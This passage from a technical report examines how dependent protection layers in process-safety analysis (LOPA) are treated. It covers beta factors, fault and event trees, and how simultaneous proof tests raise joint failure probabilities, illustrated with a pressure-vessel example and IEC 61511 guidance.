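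- The third estimate is the probability that another given member of the group has failed if one has. It depends on the size of the group, which the records did not show. Assuming groups of nine, the size of the largest event, it comes to 18 percent.

They gave the third estimate the most weight and then adjusted it by judgement. Their suggested values are two to four times those in SINTEF's 2013 data handbook:

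| Equipment | Hidden dangerous failures | Of these, in common-cause events | Suggested β (2015) | β in 2013 handbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 12% | 5% |
| Blowdown valves | 73 | 17 | 12% | 5% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 20% | 5% |
| Pressure relief valves | 148 | 32 | 11% | 5% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 15% | 7% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 15% | 7% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 15% | 6% |

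Every suggested value is above 10 percent, the maximum that the IEC 61508 checklist allows for this equipment. If the vessel's two trips had a β of 12 percent, they would fail together almost 13 times as often as we would calculate by multiplying their failure probabilities. The vessel would burst about once in 78,000 years, which is more often than its target allows.

The values are uncertain, however. Of the 795 failures in the table, 211 were common-cause failures, and these came from only 55 events. For fire dampers, the third estimate was 37 percent, but Hauge and colleagues chose 20 percent. β also varied widely between facilities, and for shutdown valves it ranged from 5 percent at one installation to 40 percent at another. For the vessel, a β of 5 percent gives one burst in 169,000 years and a β of 40 percent gives one in 25,000, so a plant's own record may matter more than the industry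 average.

SINTEF has since revised at least some of the figures. In *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment*, Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke (2021) cite the same 12,000 notifications as the basis for their updated beta factors. They give 10 percent for level transmitters, down from the 15 percent suggested in the 2015 study but still well above the 6 percent in the 2013 handbook. Lundteigen's 2026 text gives 1 to 10 percent as the typical range for hidden dangerous failures, so the higher field values have not replaced the older ones everywhere.

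### Can β be used for unlike layers?

The main objection to using β in LOPA is that engineers developed and fitted it for similar components, usually inside one safety system. Protection layers often differ from each other, as an operator responding to an alarm, a relief valve and a trip do. Hauge and colleagues counted joint failures only within one type of equipment, so their 12 percent applies to shutdown valves failing with other shutdown valves, not with relief valves. Lundteigen and Rausand acknowledge that representative values are hard to find for groups of mixed components. They write that analysts, lacking data to support separate values, often define only one dependent group for each combination of failures.

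The objection is weaker for layers like the vessel's two trips, which may well contain the same kinds of transmitter and valve. Hauge and colleagues also counted joint failures of valves that belonged to different safety functions. Including those failures may make their β too high for a redundant pair within one function, as they say of their first estimate, but it brings the data closer to the situation in LOPA.

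When layers are only partly alike, β can be calculated part by part. Suppose valves account for 60 percent of each trip's PFD and have a β of 12 percent, while the sensors and logic units differ between the trips and share no causes of failure. The β for the whole trip is then 0.6 × 12 percent, or 7.2 percent, and the joint failure probability is still about eight times the product of the trips' PFDs. Using different sensors leaves most of the error because the valves fail more often.

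Past failures give some indication of what could still couple layers that have no equipment in common. Hauge and colleagues list one event in which 19 shutdown valves closed too slowly because their hydraulic connections were badly designed, and another in which 11 were of a type that opens on failure but were installed where they needed to close. Neither mistake would affect a relief valve. But they attribute only 45 percent of the common-cause problems with shutdown valves to design. They attribute 20 percent to the environment and 35 percent to operation, maintenance and modifications, and causes of these kinds, such as cold weather or a careless crew, can affect equipment of any type.

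If the design causes were removed and the rest still applied in full, a β of 12 percent would fall to 6.6 percent. The probability that two unlike layers, each with a PFD of 0.01, fail together would then be about 7.5 times the product of their PFDs. This is a rough guess, because the percentages come from a subjective weighting and some maintenance errors are specific to one kind of valve. But leaving out the common-cause term amounts to setting β to zero, and no data support that value either.

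An engineer can also calculate how large β would have to be to change the decision, instead of choosing a value. For the vessel, that threshold is 9.2 percent. Two trips with the same type of valve could plausibly exceed it, so their independence needs a closer look. If the layers would still meet the target with a β of 20 percent, the lack of data would matter much less.

β is least suitable for a cause that the engineer can already name. Hauge and colleagues describe a facility where several shutdown valves closed too slowly during a fire. It looked like a typical common-cause failure until investigators found that the valves drew their power from one hydraulic unit. Maintenance staff had recently overhauled it and had probably left air in the lines. Hauge and colleagues recommend modelling such a unit as a separate source of failure, which an engineer can do in a fault tree.

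## How do fault trees and event trees count a cause that two layers share?

A fault tree is a diagram that traces one failure back to the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it. Lundteigen dates the method to 1962, when Bell Telephone Laboratories used it to assess the reliability of the Minuteman, an American intercontinental missile. The engineer puts the failure under study, called the top event, at the top of the diagram. For the vessel, it could be "both trips fail to act when the pressure rises". The engineer then adds the causes of that failure below it, and their causes below them, down to basic events such as a stuck valve, where the analysis stops.

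Logic gates connect the levels of a fault tree. The event above an AND gate happens only if all the gate's inputs happen, while the event above an OR gate needs only one. If the inputs are independent, their probabilities multiply at an AND gate and, if small, roughly add at an OR gate. LOPA handles only AND logic, as the consultancy Kenexis points out, because the accident needs the initiating event and the failure of every layer. In a fault tree, the engineer also draws what is inside each layer and may then find the same basic event under two of them.

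### Minimal cut sets

A cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any event would leave a combination that is not enough.

Lundteigen's example is a fire-water system with two pumps, which draw on one water source and run on one engine. When a pressure transmitter and a controller register a drop in pressure, a valve opens and lets water into the sprinklers. The system has six minimal cut sets. Five consist of a single event:

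- the valve fails
- the engine fails
- the pressure transmitter fails
- the pressure controller fails
- a common cause disables both pumps

The sixth minimal cut set is the pair "pump 1 fails and pump 2 fails". "The engine fails and pump 1 fails" is also a cut set, but not a minimal one, because the engine's failure alone is enough. The second pump therefore protects the site only against separate faults in the pumps.

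### Two trips with one transmitter

Suppose the vessel's two trips read the same pressure transmitter, which fails with probability 0.003. The remaining parts of each trip, such as its valve, are its own and fail with probability 0.007, which brings each trip's PFD to 0.01. Write T for a failure of the transmitter, and R1 and R2 for failures in the rest of trip 1 and trip 2. Both trips fail if

(T or R1) and (T or R2)

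Multiplying out the brackets gives four combinations:

| Combination | Probability if every event were separate |
|---|---|
| T and T | 0.003 × 0.003 = 0.000009 |
| T and R2 | 0.003 × 0.007 = 0.000021 |
| R1 and T | 0.007 × 0.003 = 0.000021 |
| R1 and R2 | 0.007 × 0.007 = 0.000049 |

These add up to 0.0001, the figure that LOPA gets by multiplying the two PFDs. But the plant has only one transmitter, so "T and T" is the same event as T, and its probability is 0.003 instead of 0.000009. T is therefore a cut set on its own. The two middle combinations contain T and drop out, which leaves T alone, and R1 together with R2:

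P(both fail) ≈ 0.003 + 0.007² = 0.003049

The usual formula for combining cut sets, 1 − (1 − 0.003)(1 − 0.000049), accounts for demands on which both cut sets occur and gives the same answer, to four figures, as adding the two probabilities.

| Method | Both trips fail, per 10,000 demands | Vessel bursts once in |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying the PFDs | 1 | 1,000,000 years |
| Fault tree | 30.5 | 33,000 years |
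| No-credit rule | 100 | 10,000 years |

Multiplying the failure probabilities passes a design whose burst frequency is three times the target of one in 100,000 years. The no-credit rule correctly rejects the design but overstates the accident frequency by a factor of 3.3, because it gives no credit for the second trip, which still works on about 70 percent of the demands on which the first has failed.

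Which shortcut is worse depends on how often the shared part fails. With each trip's PFD kept at 0.01:

| Failure probability of the shared part | Both trips fail, per 10,000 demands | Multiplication is too low by a factor of | The no-credit rule is too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 9.3 |
| 0.003 | 30.5 | 30.5 | 3.3 |
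| 0.005 | 50 | 50 | 2.0 |

Multiplication and the no-credit rule give equally large errors when the shared part fails about 9 times in 10,000 demands. The no-credit rule greatly overestimates the chance that both layers fail when the shared part is very reliable, such as a good logic unit, while multiplication greatly underestimates it when the shared part is an ordinary transmitter or valve.

The shared part also limits how much the two layers together can reduce the risk. *Optimal SIL Allocation to the Safety Functions Implemented over Layers of Protection* (Alijagic, 2025) considers a gas leak at an oil and gas site. One layer isolates the leaking section and switches off electrical equipment that could ignite the gas. If that fails, another layer releases the pressure and starts the fire-water pumps. A single logic unit runs both layers, and if it fails with probability 0.0001, they cannot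 reduce the risk by more than a factor of 10,000, however good their other parts are.

For the vessel, this ceiling is 1 / 0.003, or 333. The automatic protection has to reduce the accident frequency by a factor of 1,000, so no improvement to the valves would be enough. The company has to use a better transmitter or stop relying on a single transmitter.

Layers can also reduce risk by much less than the limit set by a shared component. If two trips, each with a PFD of 0.01, shared a logic unit like the one in Alijagic's example, they would fail together with probability 0.0001 + 0.0099², or 0.000198. They would reduce the risk by a factor of about 5,000, which is half the logic unit's limit of 10,000 and half the factor calculated by multiplying the two PFDs.

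### Named causes and beta factors

The transmitter appears separately in the vessel's fault tree because the engineer can identify it on a drawing. Other shared causes are harder to identify. Lundteigen and Rausand use a pair of pressure sensors to show two ways to include such causes. Explicit modelling gives each shared cause, such as human error, vibration, wrong calibration or a plugged pipe, its own basic event. Implicit modelling combines them into a single event, "both fail due to a common cause", and uses a beta factor to obtain its probability.

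Modelling each shared cause explicitly shows the engineer what to repair, but it requires a probability for every cause and omits any that nobody thought of. A beta factor estimated from failure records includes causes that nobody has named, but it doesn't show which one to fix. An engineer can use both methods in one tree, as long as the tree doesn't count any cause twice. For example, if the records behind a beta factor include calibration errors, adding a separate event for calibration errors would count them again.

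For the vessel, the shared transmitter can stay as a named event while a beta factor covers the other parts of the trips. With β at 10 percent for those parts, the result is

0.003 + (0.9 × 0.007)² + 0.1 × 0.007 = 0.00374

The vessel then bursts about once in 27,000 years, and the transmitter accounts for 80 percent of the joint failures. If each trip had its own transmitter, with β at 10 percent for the whole trip, the vessel would burst once in 93,000 years, still just short of the target.

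### Why add common causes last?

An engineer can draw common-cause events into the fault tree from the start. Lundteigen and Rausand instead describe a procedure that finds the minimal cut sets first, as if all failures were independent, and then adds common causes to each set. In a large tree, two valves of the same type may be far apart, and it is not obvious where to put an event that disables both. With the list of minimal cut sets, the engineer can check whether any set contains both valves. If none does, the pair needs no common-cause term.

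The engineer then checks each set for components that share a feature, such as location, manufacturer or maintenance crew, and assigns a β to each group of such components. One set may contain several groups. In Lundteigen and Rausand's example of a set with five components, the first two share one cause, the last two share another, and the third is independent.

Suppose each of the five has a PFD of 0.01. If all were independent, they would fail together once in 10 billion demands. With a β of 5 percent in each pair, the probability becomes

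0.00059 × 0.01 × 0.00059 = 0.0000000035

or 35 times as high. Most of this comes from only three events: the two shared causes and the failure of the third component. Lundteigen writes that analysts sometimes stop listing cut sets beyond four events because such combinations are so unlikely. An analyst who did this before adding the common causes would discard the set, although three events are enough to produce the failure.

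Lundteigen and Rausand acknowledge that their procedure takes more manual work, and they warn against counting the same shared cause more than once. Suppose a trip has three transmitters and stops working if any two of them fail. This gives three minimal cut sets, one for each pair. If each transmitter has a PFD of 0.01 and β is 5 percent, a shared cause disables all three with probability 0.0005. Adding that probability for every pair would give 0.0015, three times the correct figure.

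*Improved methods for reliability assessments of safety-critical systems* applies the same idea to blowout preventers, the valve assemblies that seal an oil well in an emergency. Adding common causes to the cut sets raised the calculated failure probabilities, making the results more conservative.

### Event trees and their branches

A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its causes, while an event tree works forwards from an initiating event through the success or failure of each layer. The frequency of the outcome at the end of each event tree path is the frequency of the initiating event times the probabilities along that path. Teaching slides from Purdue University present LOPA's arithmetic as a "simplified event tree", in which only the path where every layer fails leads to an accident.

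Lundteigen explains in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* that each branch probability in an event tree is conditional on what happened earlier on the path. If the analyst writes 0.01 at trip 2's branch regardless of what happened to trip 1, the tree gives the same one in a million as the LOPA worksheet, and drawing the other branches does not correct the error from dependence.

Lundteigen gives the example of a plant where a fire breaks out once in ten years and the detection system fails on 1 percent of fires. Firefighters have a 90 percent chance of putting out the fire if the system works and a 50 percent chance if it fails. Averaged over all fires, they fail with probability 0.104. Multiplying the averages gives 0.01 × 0.104, so a fire that is neither detected nor put out would occur once in 9,600 years. The event tree branch for failed detection uses the firefighters' failure probability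 in that case, 0.5. This gives 0.01 × 0.5, so such a fire occurs once in 2,000 years.

At the vessel, the branch for trip 2 needs two different values:

- If trip 1 has failed, trip 2 fails with probability 0.003049 / 0.01, or about 0.305.
- If trip 1 has worked, the transmitter must be in order, so trip 2 fails with probability 0.007.

The analyst can also give the transmitter its own branch, ahead of the trips. On the path where the transmitter has failed, both trips fail. On the other path, they fail independently with probability 0.007 each, so multiplying their probabilities is correct.

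For larger systems it is safer to attach a fault tree to each branch and combine their cut sets by computer. *Finding minimal cut sets in combined event- and fault tree systems* (Vatn, 2011) describes how to do this and works through a small case with basic events B1 to B7. The initiating event occurs if B1 happens together with B2, B3 or B4. The only barrier fails if B5 happens together with B6, B7 or B2. B2 is in both fault trees, and could be a power cut that upsets the process and weakens the barrier.

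Pairing each of the three cut sets for the initiating event with each of the three for the barrier gives nine combinations. One of them is B1, B2, B5 and B2, which reduces to B1, B2 and B5. Four of the other combinations contain these three events plus one more, so they are not minimal. Vatn's final list omits only two of those four and so has seven sets, but by the memo's own definition there are five.

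If every basic event has a probability of 0.01, the initiating event and the barrier's failure each have a probability of 0.000297, and multiplying them gives 9 in 100 million. The five cut sets give about 1 in a million, which is 12 times as high. Nearly all of that comes from the cut set that contains B2.

Paths on which a barrier works need a similar check. If B2 caused the initiating event, the analyst cannot explain the barrier's success by assuming that B2 did not happen. Vatn removes such combinations as impossible.

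### Published comparisons

Several studies compare LOPA with these fuller models on plant examples. The abstracts of the four best-known studies describe the designs and conclusions but give no figures, so they are better evidence of the direction of the errors than of their size.

In *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis*, Jin and Summers (2015) studied a long-distance gas pipeline. They distinguished layers that share a component, fully independent layers, and "pseudo-independent" layers, which have separate components but are subject to common-cause failures. They modelled the accident scenarios with event trees and the layers with fault trees, and solved the two together. According to their abstract, assuming independence may be too optimistic for partly dependent layers, while ignoring the protection they still provide is pessimistic. Of the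 two shortcuts for the vessel, one is likewise too optimistic and the other pessimistic.

The AIChE conference paper *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* (2008) examined layers that are "almost" independent. Such layers may use the same air, electricity or cooling water, share a component, or stand where one fire could reach them all. The paper built fault trees of simple examples for each situation. It also compared LOPA's power-of-ten values with best estimates for the components, because rounding can change how important a shared part appears.

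*Evaluating non-independent protection layers* (Stack, 2009) has a closely matching abstract and also claims that a control system and a safety system that share inputs and outputs can perform better overall than two systems that each have their own.

A variation on the vessel example shows how this can happen. Suppose the company buys two transmitters, each with a PFD of 0.003. If each trip has its own transmitter, a fault in trip 1's transmitter and a stuck valve in trip 2 together disable both trips. If both trips can act on either transmitter, trip 1 still works when those two faults occur. If all failures are independent, this change lowers the joint failure probability from 1 in 10,000 to 0.58 in 10,000.

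The advantage shrinks if the transmitters have common-cause failures. With a β of 10 percent between them, sharing lowers the probability only from 3.9 to 3.6 in 10,000. The calculation also assumes that the extra wiring and logic add no faults. Stack writes that companies can manage the maintenance and operational problems of linked systems, but these problems are a further disadvantage of sharing.

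The butane case is a more common kind of dispute over LOPA. *Supporting LOPA with Fault Tree Analysis*, a 2023 conference paper, and a 2024 CEP Magazine article with the same title describe the filling of a butane sphere, a large round storage tank. The filling controls, the operator's alarm and the automatic trip all use the same pair of level transmitters. Unlike LOPA, a fault tree can credit the protection that remains when only one transmitter has failed.

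Suppose the vessel's alarm and both trips can similarly act on either of two transmitters, again with a PFD of 0.003 each and a β of 10 percent. Under the no-credit rule, only one trip would count, with its listed PFD of 0.01, and the vessel would burst once in 1,000 years. In the fault tree, both transmitters fail with probability 0.000307 and the other combinations add very little, so the vessel bursts about once in 32,000 years. That is much less often than LOPA would estimate, but about 30 times as often as multiplying all three PFDs would give.

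In the butane sphere, the same transmitters also control the filling. If both read too low, the controls may keep filling the sphere while the alarm stays silent and the trip does not act. The failure of both transmitters is then the initiating event and also disables both layers, so the analyst must not multiply its probability by a separate frequency for a control failure.

Cases like this probably give a one-sided picture of LOPA's errors. A company has a reason to pay for a fault tree when LOPA results require another safeguard, but nobody has the same incentive to check a design that passes LOPA because the analyst missed a shared part. Kenexis, which offers a webinar on a butane sphere, has a commercial interest in such analyses and stresses that pessimistic LOPA results can lead to costly safeguards. *Analysis of a Complex Protection Scheme with Component Sharing between Protection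 Layers*, which moves from LOPA to a fault tree for a batch reactor, recommends its approach for LOPA scenarios that are "difficult to close".

In *Probability and frequency calculations related to protection layers revisited* (2014), Folleau, Signoret and colleagues applied common methods for calculating failure probabilities and frequencies to very simple systems, compared the results with fault trees, and concluded that the methods were debatable. They paid particular attention to layers that have to act because the control system has failed. Whether such layers are independent of the control system depends partly on the order in which the failures occur, and multiplying probabilities doesn't account for that order.

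A presentation by a risk engineer at Technip Energies does give numbers. Iddir (2022), in *LOPA method*, calculated how often a storage tank would overflow and the spill would escape its retention basin. The initiating event is a wrong estimate of the tank's capacity, which happens once in five years. Three barriers follow: the normal level control with its valve, a separate safety level sensor with its own valve, and the basin. Iddir calculated the frequency in three ways:

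| Method | PFD of level control | PFD of safety system | PFD of basin | Spills per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOPA with standard values | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2 in a million |
| Multiplication with PFDs from fault trees | 0.135 | 0.041 | 0.01 | 11 in a million |
| Linked calculation | 0.135 | 0.041 | 0.01 | 20 in a million |

The LOPA result is too low by a factor of ten, mostly because of the standard PFDs. Replacing them with calculated values raises the frequency by a factor of 5.5, mainly because the safety system's calculated PFD is four times the standard value. Linking the barriers in one model, with every PFD unchanged, raises the frequency by a further factor of 1.8.

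This factor of 1.8 is the error from multiplying, and it includes more than the effect of shared causes. A linked model can also account for how the barriers' failure probabilities rise and fall between proof tests. Iddir sets these tests two years apart for the level control and one year apart for the safety system.

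## Why is multiplying average failure probabilities wrong even when layers share no parts?

Two layers that share no parts or causes of failure can still depend on each other through their proof tests. Hidden faults accumulate between tests, so if a crew tests both layers on the same day, both are most likely to fail at the same time. For two layers like the vessel's trips, the product of their average PFDs is then too low by a factor of 4/3.

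### The saw-tooth

Suppose a trip develops hidden dangerous faults at a rate λ, and a crew tests it at intervals of τ and repairs any fault at once. At a time t after the last test, the probability that the trip has a hidden fault is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. This probability follows a sawtooth pattern, rising almost linearly from zero to about λτ between tests and dropping back to zero at each test.

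The average, λτ/2, is half the peak. In *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand treat it as a long-run average, provided the test interval never changes and every test leaves the trip as good as new.

With yearly tests, a PFD of 0.01 means that λ is 0.02 per year, or one hidden fault in fifty years. If a crew tests both of the vessel's trips on the same day, their failure probabilities develop like this:

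| Months since the tests | Probability that a given trip has failed | Both have failed, per 10,000 demands |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.015 | 2.25 |
| 12 | 0.02 | 4 |

The joint probability equals the product on the worksheet halfway through the year. It is lower before then, by at most 1 in 10,000, and higher afterwards, by up to 3 in 10,000, so its average over the year is higher than the product. If the regulator is equally likely to fail on any day, 58 percent of the joint failures happen in the last three months before the tests.

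### Two layers with one test date

Let the layers have failure rates λ₁ and λ₂ and the same test interval τ. At any given moment they fail independently, so multiplying is correct for that moment and gives λ₁t × λ₂t. The average over the interval is

(1/τ) × ∫ λ₁λ₂t² dt, from 0 to τ, = λ₁λ₂τ²/3

LOPA averages each layer before multiplying:

(λ₁τ/2) × (λ₂τ/2) = λ₁λ₂τ²/4

The true average probability that both layers fail together is 4/3 of the product of their average failure probabilities. The difference, λ₁λ₂τ²/12, is the covariance of the two failure probabilities, which both depend on the time since the last test. The failure rates and the test interval cancel out of the ratio, so buying better trips or testing them more often doesn't change it.

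Signoret (2014), in *ISO/TR 12489*, a technical report on calculating the reliability of safety systems, gives the same result in terms of how long hidden faults last. A hidden fault in one device lasts half a test interval on average. A joint failure of two devices lasts a third of an interval on average, because it begins when the later of the two faults appears. Multiplying the average failure probabilities amounts to assuming that joint failures last only a quarter of an interval.

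For the vessel's trips, the joint failure probability rises from 1 to 1.33 in 10,000, and the vessel bursts once in 750,000 years instead of once in a million. The calculation assumes the alarm layer's PFD stays constant at 0.1, which is reasonable if most of its failures are operator mistakes.

The calculation also assumes that demands come evenly through the year. If the crew services the pressure regulator on the same day as the trips, and the regulator's failure rate then grows steadily from zero with wear, most demands come late in the year, when the trips are most likely to have failed. This raises the factor from 4/3 to 2.

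### More layers and redundant layers

With m layers on one test date, the joint failure probability grows as the mth power of time. The average of tᵐ over the interval is τᵐ/(m + 1), while the product of the averages contains τᵐ/2ᵐ. The understatement factor is therefore

2ᵐ/(m + 1)

or 1.33 for two layers, 2 for three and 3.2 for four. The 61508 Association's *Reliability* (2024) derives the same factors for redundant devices inside one trip, where the same arithmetic applies.

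The error is larger for layers that are internally redundant. Suppose each of two layers has two devices, either of which can stop the accident. A layer then fails with probability (λt)², which rises slowly at first and steeply toward the end of the interval. Its average PFD is (λτ)²/3. The average probability that both layers fail together is λ₁²λ₂²τ⁴/5, but the product of their PFDs is λ₁²λ₂²τ⁴/9, so multiplying understates the risk by a factor of 1.8.

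Signoret states that LOPA overestimates the risk reduction by 25 percent for two simple layers and by 44 percent for two redundant ones. Multiplying the average failure probabilities gives an accident frequency that is below the true one by these percentages. The true frequency is therefore 33 percent higher than the calculated one for simple layers and 80 percent higher for redundant ones.

For real redundant layers, the factor is probably closer to 4/3 than to 9/5, because of common-cause failures inside each layer. The probability of such a failure grows in proportion to time, as it does for a single device. If each device has a PFD of 0.01 and the β inside each layer is 10 percent, common causes account for about 90 percent of the layer's PFD, and the factor for two such layers is 1.37.

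### Averaging last

Drawing a fault tree does not remove this error. According to Lundteigen and Rausand, most fault tree programs average the probability of each basic event before combining the events, as LOPA does with layers. They suggest multiplying the result for each minimal cut set by 2ᵐ/(m + 1), where m is the number of events in the set. This factor is right, but they wrongly state in their slides that the correct result for two components is 3/4 of the usual approximation. The approximation is 3/4 of the correct result.

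The correction factor is 1 for a cut set with one event, so the correction hardly changes the result for a fault tree dominated by a shared component. When the vessel's trips read one transmitter, the correction raises the probability of faults in both trips' other parts from 0.49 to 0.65 in 10,000, but the transmitter alone contributes 30 in 10,000.

ISO/TR 12489 avoids correction factors by averaging only at the end. In the procedure Signoret describes, the analyst calculates each component's failure probability at many moments across the plant's operating period, uses the fault tree to combine the values at each moment into a probability for the top event, and then averages the top event's probabilities. This also works when components have different test dates and intervals, and it shows how high the risk climbs between tests, which an average does not.

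The order of the steps matters much less at an OR gate. Signoret gives an example with two components, each with an average PFD of 0.05. The usual calculation gives a probability of 0.0975 that at least one has failed. The correct value is 0.0937 if both are tested on the same date, so the usual result is only 4 percent too high, which is a cautious error. LOPA multiplies the PFDs of all its layers, as at an AND gate, where the error is larger and, with simultaneous tests, makes the result too low.

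### Staggered tests

Signoret uses the same two components for the AND gate. Each develops a hidden fault at a rate of 1 in 10,000 per hour, and a crew tests each one every 1,000 hours. His slide gives the product as 0.00225, but 0.05 × 0.05 is 0.0025, which his OR-gate figure of 0.0975 also implies.

| | Average joint failure probability | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied averages | 0.0025 | none |
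| Both tests at the same time | 0.00313 | 0.00905 |
| Tests half an interval apart | 0.00192 | 0.0046 |

If two components are tested at the same time, multiplying their average failure probabilities gives a result that is too low by a factor of 1.25. If the tests are staggered, the result is too high by a factor of 1.3, because one component has always been tested fairly recently when the other is due for a test, which makes the covariance between their failure probabilities negative. Staggering also halves the highest combined failure probability.

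These means are slightly lower than the simple formulas give, mainly because λt overstates the probability of a fault once λt approaches 10 percent. The 61508 Association uses the straight-line approximation and averages λt × (λt + λτ/2) over half a test interval, which gives 5/6 of the product of the average failure probabilities. For the vessel, testing trip 2 six months after trip 1 gives a joint failure probability of 0.83 in 10,000, which corresponds to one burst in 1.2 million years.

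The gap does not have to be exactly half an interval. The 61508 Association sets up the calculation for any gap. If a is the gap as a fraction of the interval, working it through gives

understatement factor = 4/3 − 2a(1 − a)

| Gap between yearly tests | Understatement factor |
|---|---|
| None | 1.33 |
| 1 month | 1.18 |
| 11 weeks | 1.00 |
| 3 months | 0.96 |
| 6 months | 0.83 |

A gap of eleven weeks between the two test dates is enough to make the product correct. Averaged over all possible gaps, the factor is exactly 1, so multiplication is unbiased if the test dates are unrelated.

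The effect of timing is also weaker if the layers have different test intervals. If a crew tests one layer every year and another every two years, and does both tests on the same day when both are due, the factor falls from 1.33 to 1.17. The barriers in Iddir's storage tank example had these two intervals. If they behaved like single devices, timing would explain only a small part of the factor of 1.8 that he obtained by linking them in one model.

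The more layers there are, the more staggering helps. The 61508 Association's coefficients for evenly spaced tests, next to those for simultaneous ones, are:

| Number of layers | All tests on one day | Evenly spaced tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 5.33 | 0.41 |

A plant that tested all four of its layers on one day each year would have about six times as many joint failures as a plant that tested one layer every three months, in rotation. This is a theoretical result that assumes the layers have no common causes of failure. The 61508 Association thinks it would be very unusual for a plant to test the sensors of one trip in rotation. Tests of separate trips may be easier to stagger, but not if they require a shutdown and the plant shuts down only once a year.

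### Failures that do not follow the test schedule

The factor of 4/3 applies when the whole PFD builds up between tests, but part of it may not build up this way. Signoret's fuller formula adds the time a layer spends under test or repair, faults that the test causes, and mistakes in putting the layer back into service. If someone leaves an isolation valve closed after a test, the layer is as unlikely to work in the first week of the test interval as in the last.

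Suppose a share s₁ of one layer's PFD and a share s₂ of the other's build up between tests, while the rest is constant. Only the parts that build up contribute to the covariance, and the factor for simultaneous tests becomes

1 + s₁s₂/3

If half of each trip's PFD is constant, the factor is 1.08. For a trip paired with an alarm layer, where hidden equipment faults account for only a tenth of the alarm layer's PFD, the factor is at most 1.03. The vessel's two trips are therefore the only pair of layers for which the test date makes a noticeable difference.

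The 61508 Association points out that faults missed by the regular test stay hidden until a more thorough test, a refurbishment or a replacement, and that these events are also likely to coincide with the regular tests. Suppose the yearly test finds 90 percent of the faults in each trip, and the company replaces both trips together every ten years. The other 10 percent of faults stay hidden ten times as long and account for slightly more than half of the average PFD. Both trips are therefore at their worst in the tenth year. If the company tests both on the same day, their combined average PFD is 1.18 times the product of their separate averages. Staggering the yearly tests lowers this factor to about 1.06, so the product still slightly understates the risk. For the product to overstate the risk, the company would also have to replace the trips in different years.

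### Annex J of IEC 61511-3

Safety systems with no common parts are still dependent if one test schedule makes their failure probabilities rise and fall together. Signoret uses the term "systemic dependencies" for this effect of test timing and names IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industry, as one of the documents that explain it. Annex J of IEC 61511-3 (2016), the standard's guidance on setting SILs, covers plants that rely on several safety systems and introduces the term.

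The annex compares conventional calculations with accurate ones and gives corrective coefficients for the accident frequency when all proof tests are simultaneous. Signoret's two cases correspond to coefficients of 4/3 for simple systems and 9/5 for redundant ones. The annex also uses fault trees and related methods to examine common-cause failures between two systems and the effect of staggering their tests.

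Some models of repair follow each component from one state to the next. In Signoret's version, a component goes from working to hidden fault, then to known fault when a test finds the fault, and then to repair only when the maintenance team is free. If the team is still working on trip 1, trip 2 has to wait, so trip 1's failure keeps trip 2 out of order for longer. An ordinary fault tree cannot represent this because it treats the basic events as independent. Instead, a computer simulates many possible histories of the plant, 50,000 in one of Signoret's examples, and records how much of the time the safety function is unavailable.

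The size of this effect depends on how long repairs take and whether the plant keeps running during them. If a crew tests both of the vessel's trips on the same day each year, it finds both failed in 4 years out of 10,000. If the plant then ran for a week before either trip was repaired, the joint failure probability would rise by 0.08 in 10,000. If it ran for three months, as it might when the equipment is on the seabed, the probability would rise by 1 in 10,000, which is equal to the whole product on the worksheet.

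The annex is guidance, so a company can comply with the standard without using it. It is also fairly new, since iTeh, a standards distributor, lists additional annexes on quantitative analysis among the changes from the 2003 edition. Under the binding part of the standard, IEC 61511-1 (2016), a company that divides a total risk reduction of more than 10,000 among several layers must either make them independent or show that their dependence is low enough, and it must consider common proof-test times. According to a note, simultaneous tests reduce the protection even when the layers use different technologies. This requirement does not apply to the vessel's trips, which need to reduce the risk only by a factor of 1,000.

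### Timing and common causes compared

Another note in IEC 61511-1 observes that once a company has separated the test dates, common-cause failures normally dominate. For the vessel they dominate even when the dates coincide. Lundteigen and Rausand combine the two effects by applying the timing correction to the independent term of the beta-factor formula:

P(both fail) ≈ ((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2

The common-cause term needs no correction, because it describes a single event that disables both trips. For the vessel's trips, joint failures per 10,000 demands are:

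| β | Without timing | Tests on the same day | Increase due to timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.31 | 16% |
| 5% | 5.90 | 6.20 | 5% |
| 10% | 10.81 | 11.08 | 2% |

With β at 5 percent, common causes account for 5 of the 6.2 joint failures and timing for 0.3. Including timing lowers the β at which the vessel misses its target from 9.2 to 8.9 percent, which is far less than the uncertainty in any estimate of β.

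Timing adds as much to the combined failure probability as common causes do only when β is about a third of the PFD. For the vessel's trips, that β is 0.3 percent, which is lower than any in the IEC 61508 checklist. For two layers that each fail once in ten demands, it is about 3 percent, which is quite possible for layers of different types. Test dates therefore matter most when the layers have little else in common, or when there are three or more of them.

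Staggering the tests can still be worthwhile when trips share causes of failure, because it also shortens the common-cause failures. With tests six months apart, a fault that disables both trips lasts three months on average before the crew finds it, instead of six. The 61508 Association says that staggering divides the common-cause effect by the number of devices, provided that a crew that finds one fault also checks the other devices. With β at 5 percent, this lowers the common-cause term from 5 to 2.5 in 10,000 and the total from 6.2 to about 3.3 in 10,000. The vessel then bursts once in 308,000 years instead of once in 161,000. Most of that improvement comes from finding common-cause failures sooner, which is possible only for faults that a test can reveal. If both valves are too weak to close against full flow and the crew tests them without flow, they will pass every test, however the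 tests are scheduled.

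## What do Bayesian networks add for layers that depend on each other?

A fault tree suits a shared cause that disables both layers outright, such as a failed transmitter. Poor maintenance, by contrast, only makes each of the vessel's trips more likely to fail. Engineers can represent this kind of condition in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which uncertain quantities directly affect others.

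### Nodes, arrows and tables

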